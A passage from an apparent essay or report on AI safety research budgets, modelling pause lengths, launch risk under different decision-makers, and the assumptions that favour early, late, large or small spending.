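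The result therefore depends on the optimistic assumption that a single year can achieve so much. If research were far less productive, or the pause much shorter, more danger would remain and an increase in productivity would matter more. Those who expect AI systems to do most safety research also expect productivity to increase by well over threefold. The last row is closest to the view of critics of early research, since Ord's nearsightedness argument implies that much early knowledge will not apply to the final system.

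Delay can also do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, slower progress only lengthens the time people spend with dangerous systems. Gan tested a rule that leaves capability research 7.7% of computing power and found that it raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research is useless.

### When safer methods lead to riskier launches

Unfortunately, the best launch date under Binder's condition depends on who makes the decision, because m does. Suppose launch risk falls at 10% a year and humanity's background hazard is 0.1% a year. Humanity as a whole should launch when the risk reaches about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps by a nuclear-armed neighbour, would launch when the risk reaches 9%. A better safety method can therefore make the risk low enough for the government to launch while it is still far above the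 level at which humanity should.

For example, suppose the risk is now 12%. The government plans to wait almost three years for it to fall to 9%. After two years, however, a treaty gives the decision to its signatories, who wait until the risk is 1%. The whole wait lasts about 25 years, and the combined chance of disaster from the wait and the launch is 3.4%. Now suppose instead that researchers publish a method at the start that halves the risk to 6%, and the government launches immediately. The system is twice as safe as it would have been that day without the method, but the chance of disaster is 6% instead of 3.4%.

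Publishing the method does harm here only because a treaty was on its way. Without the treaty, the government would have launched at 9% anyway, and the method would have reduced the danger. The warning is therefore most relevant when something is likely to restrain a reckless actor during the years it would have waited without the safer method. The warning is weak in a race where everyone launches as soon as possible, since nobody is waiting for the risk to fall. A funder who takes it seriously has a reason to support treaties and inspection along with technical research, so that there are limits on who may use a safer method when it arrives.

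### Assumptions behind different budgets

The table lists the assumptions that most affect the size or timing of a sensible budget. Several can be true at once, and some have opposite effects.

| Assumption | Budget it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will launch as soon as they can | Early and large | Only research finished beforehand can lower the risk |
| Knowledge from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones | Early | It reduces the danger of every later system |
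| Governments need to know how long a pause should last | Early | Measuring the productivity of research makes any later promise cheaper |
| Stronger models greatly improve research, and early results become outdated | Late | The same effort achieves more near the end |
| Most progress comes once researchers have the finished system | Late, with some early preparation | Money is most useful during the final pause, but staff and tests must be ready |
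| $10 billion can remove at least one part in 1,850 of Ord's AI risk | Large, for the American government | The benefit to living Americans exceeds the cost |
| Future generations count, and the danger falls after this century | Very large | Preventing extinction now preserves a very long future |
| A donor can save lives cheaply in other ways | Small, for that donor | The research has to remove about 70 times as much risk to compete |
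| Safety research also speeds up capability research | Small, or limited to selected projects | Part of the money brings the danger closer |
| Safer methods persuade reckless actors to launch before anyone can restrain them | Small, until limits on launches exist | The launch comes while the risk is still too high for everyone else |
| Safety research barely reduces the danger | Small | Neither money nor delay buys much protection |
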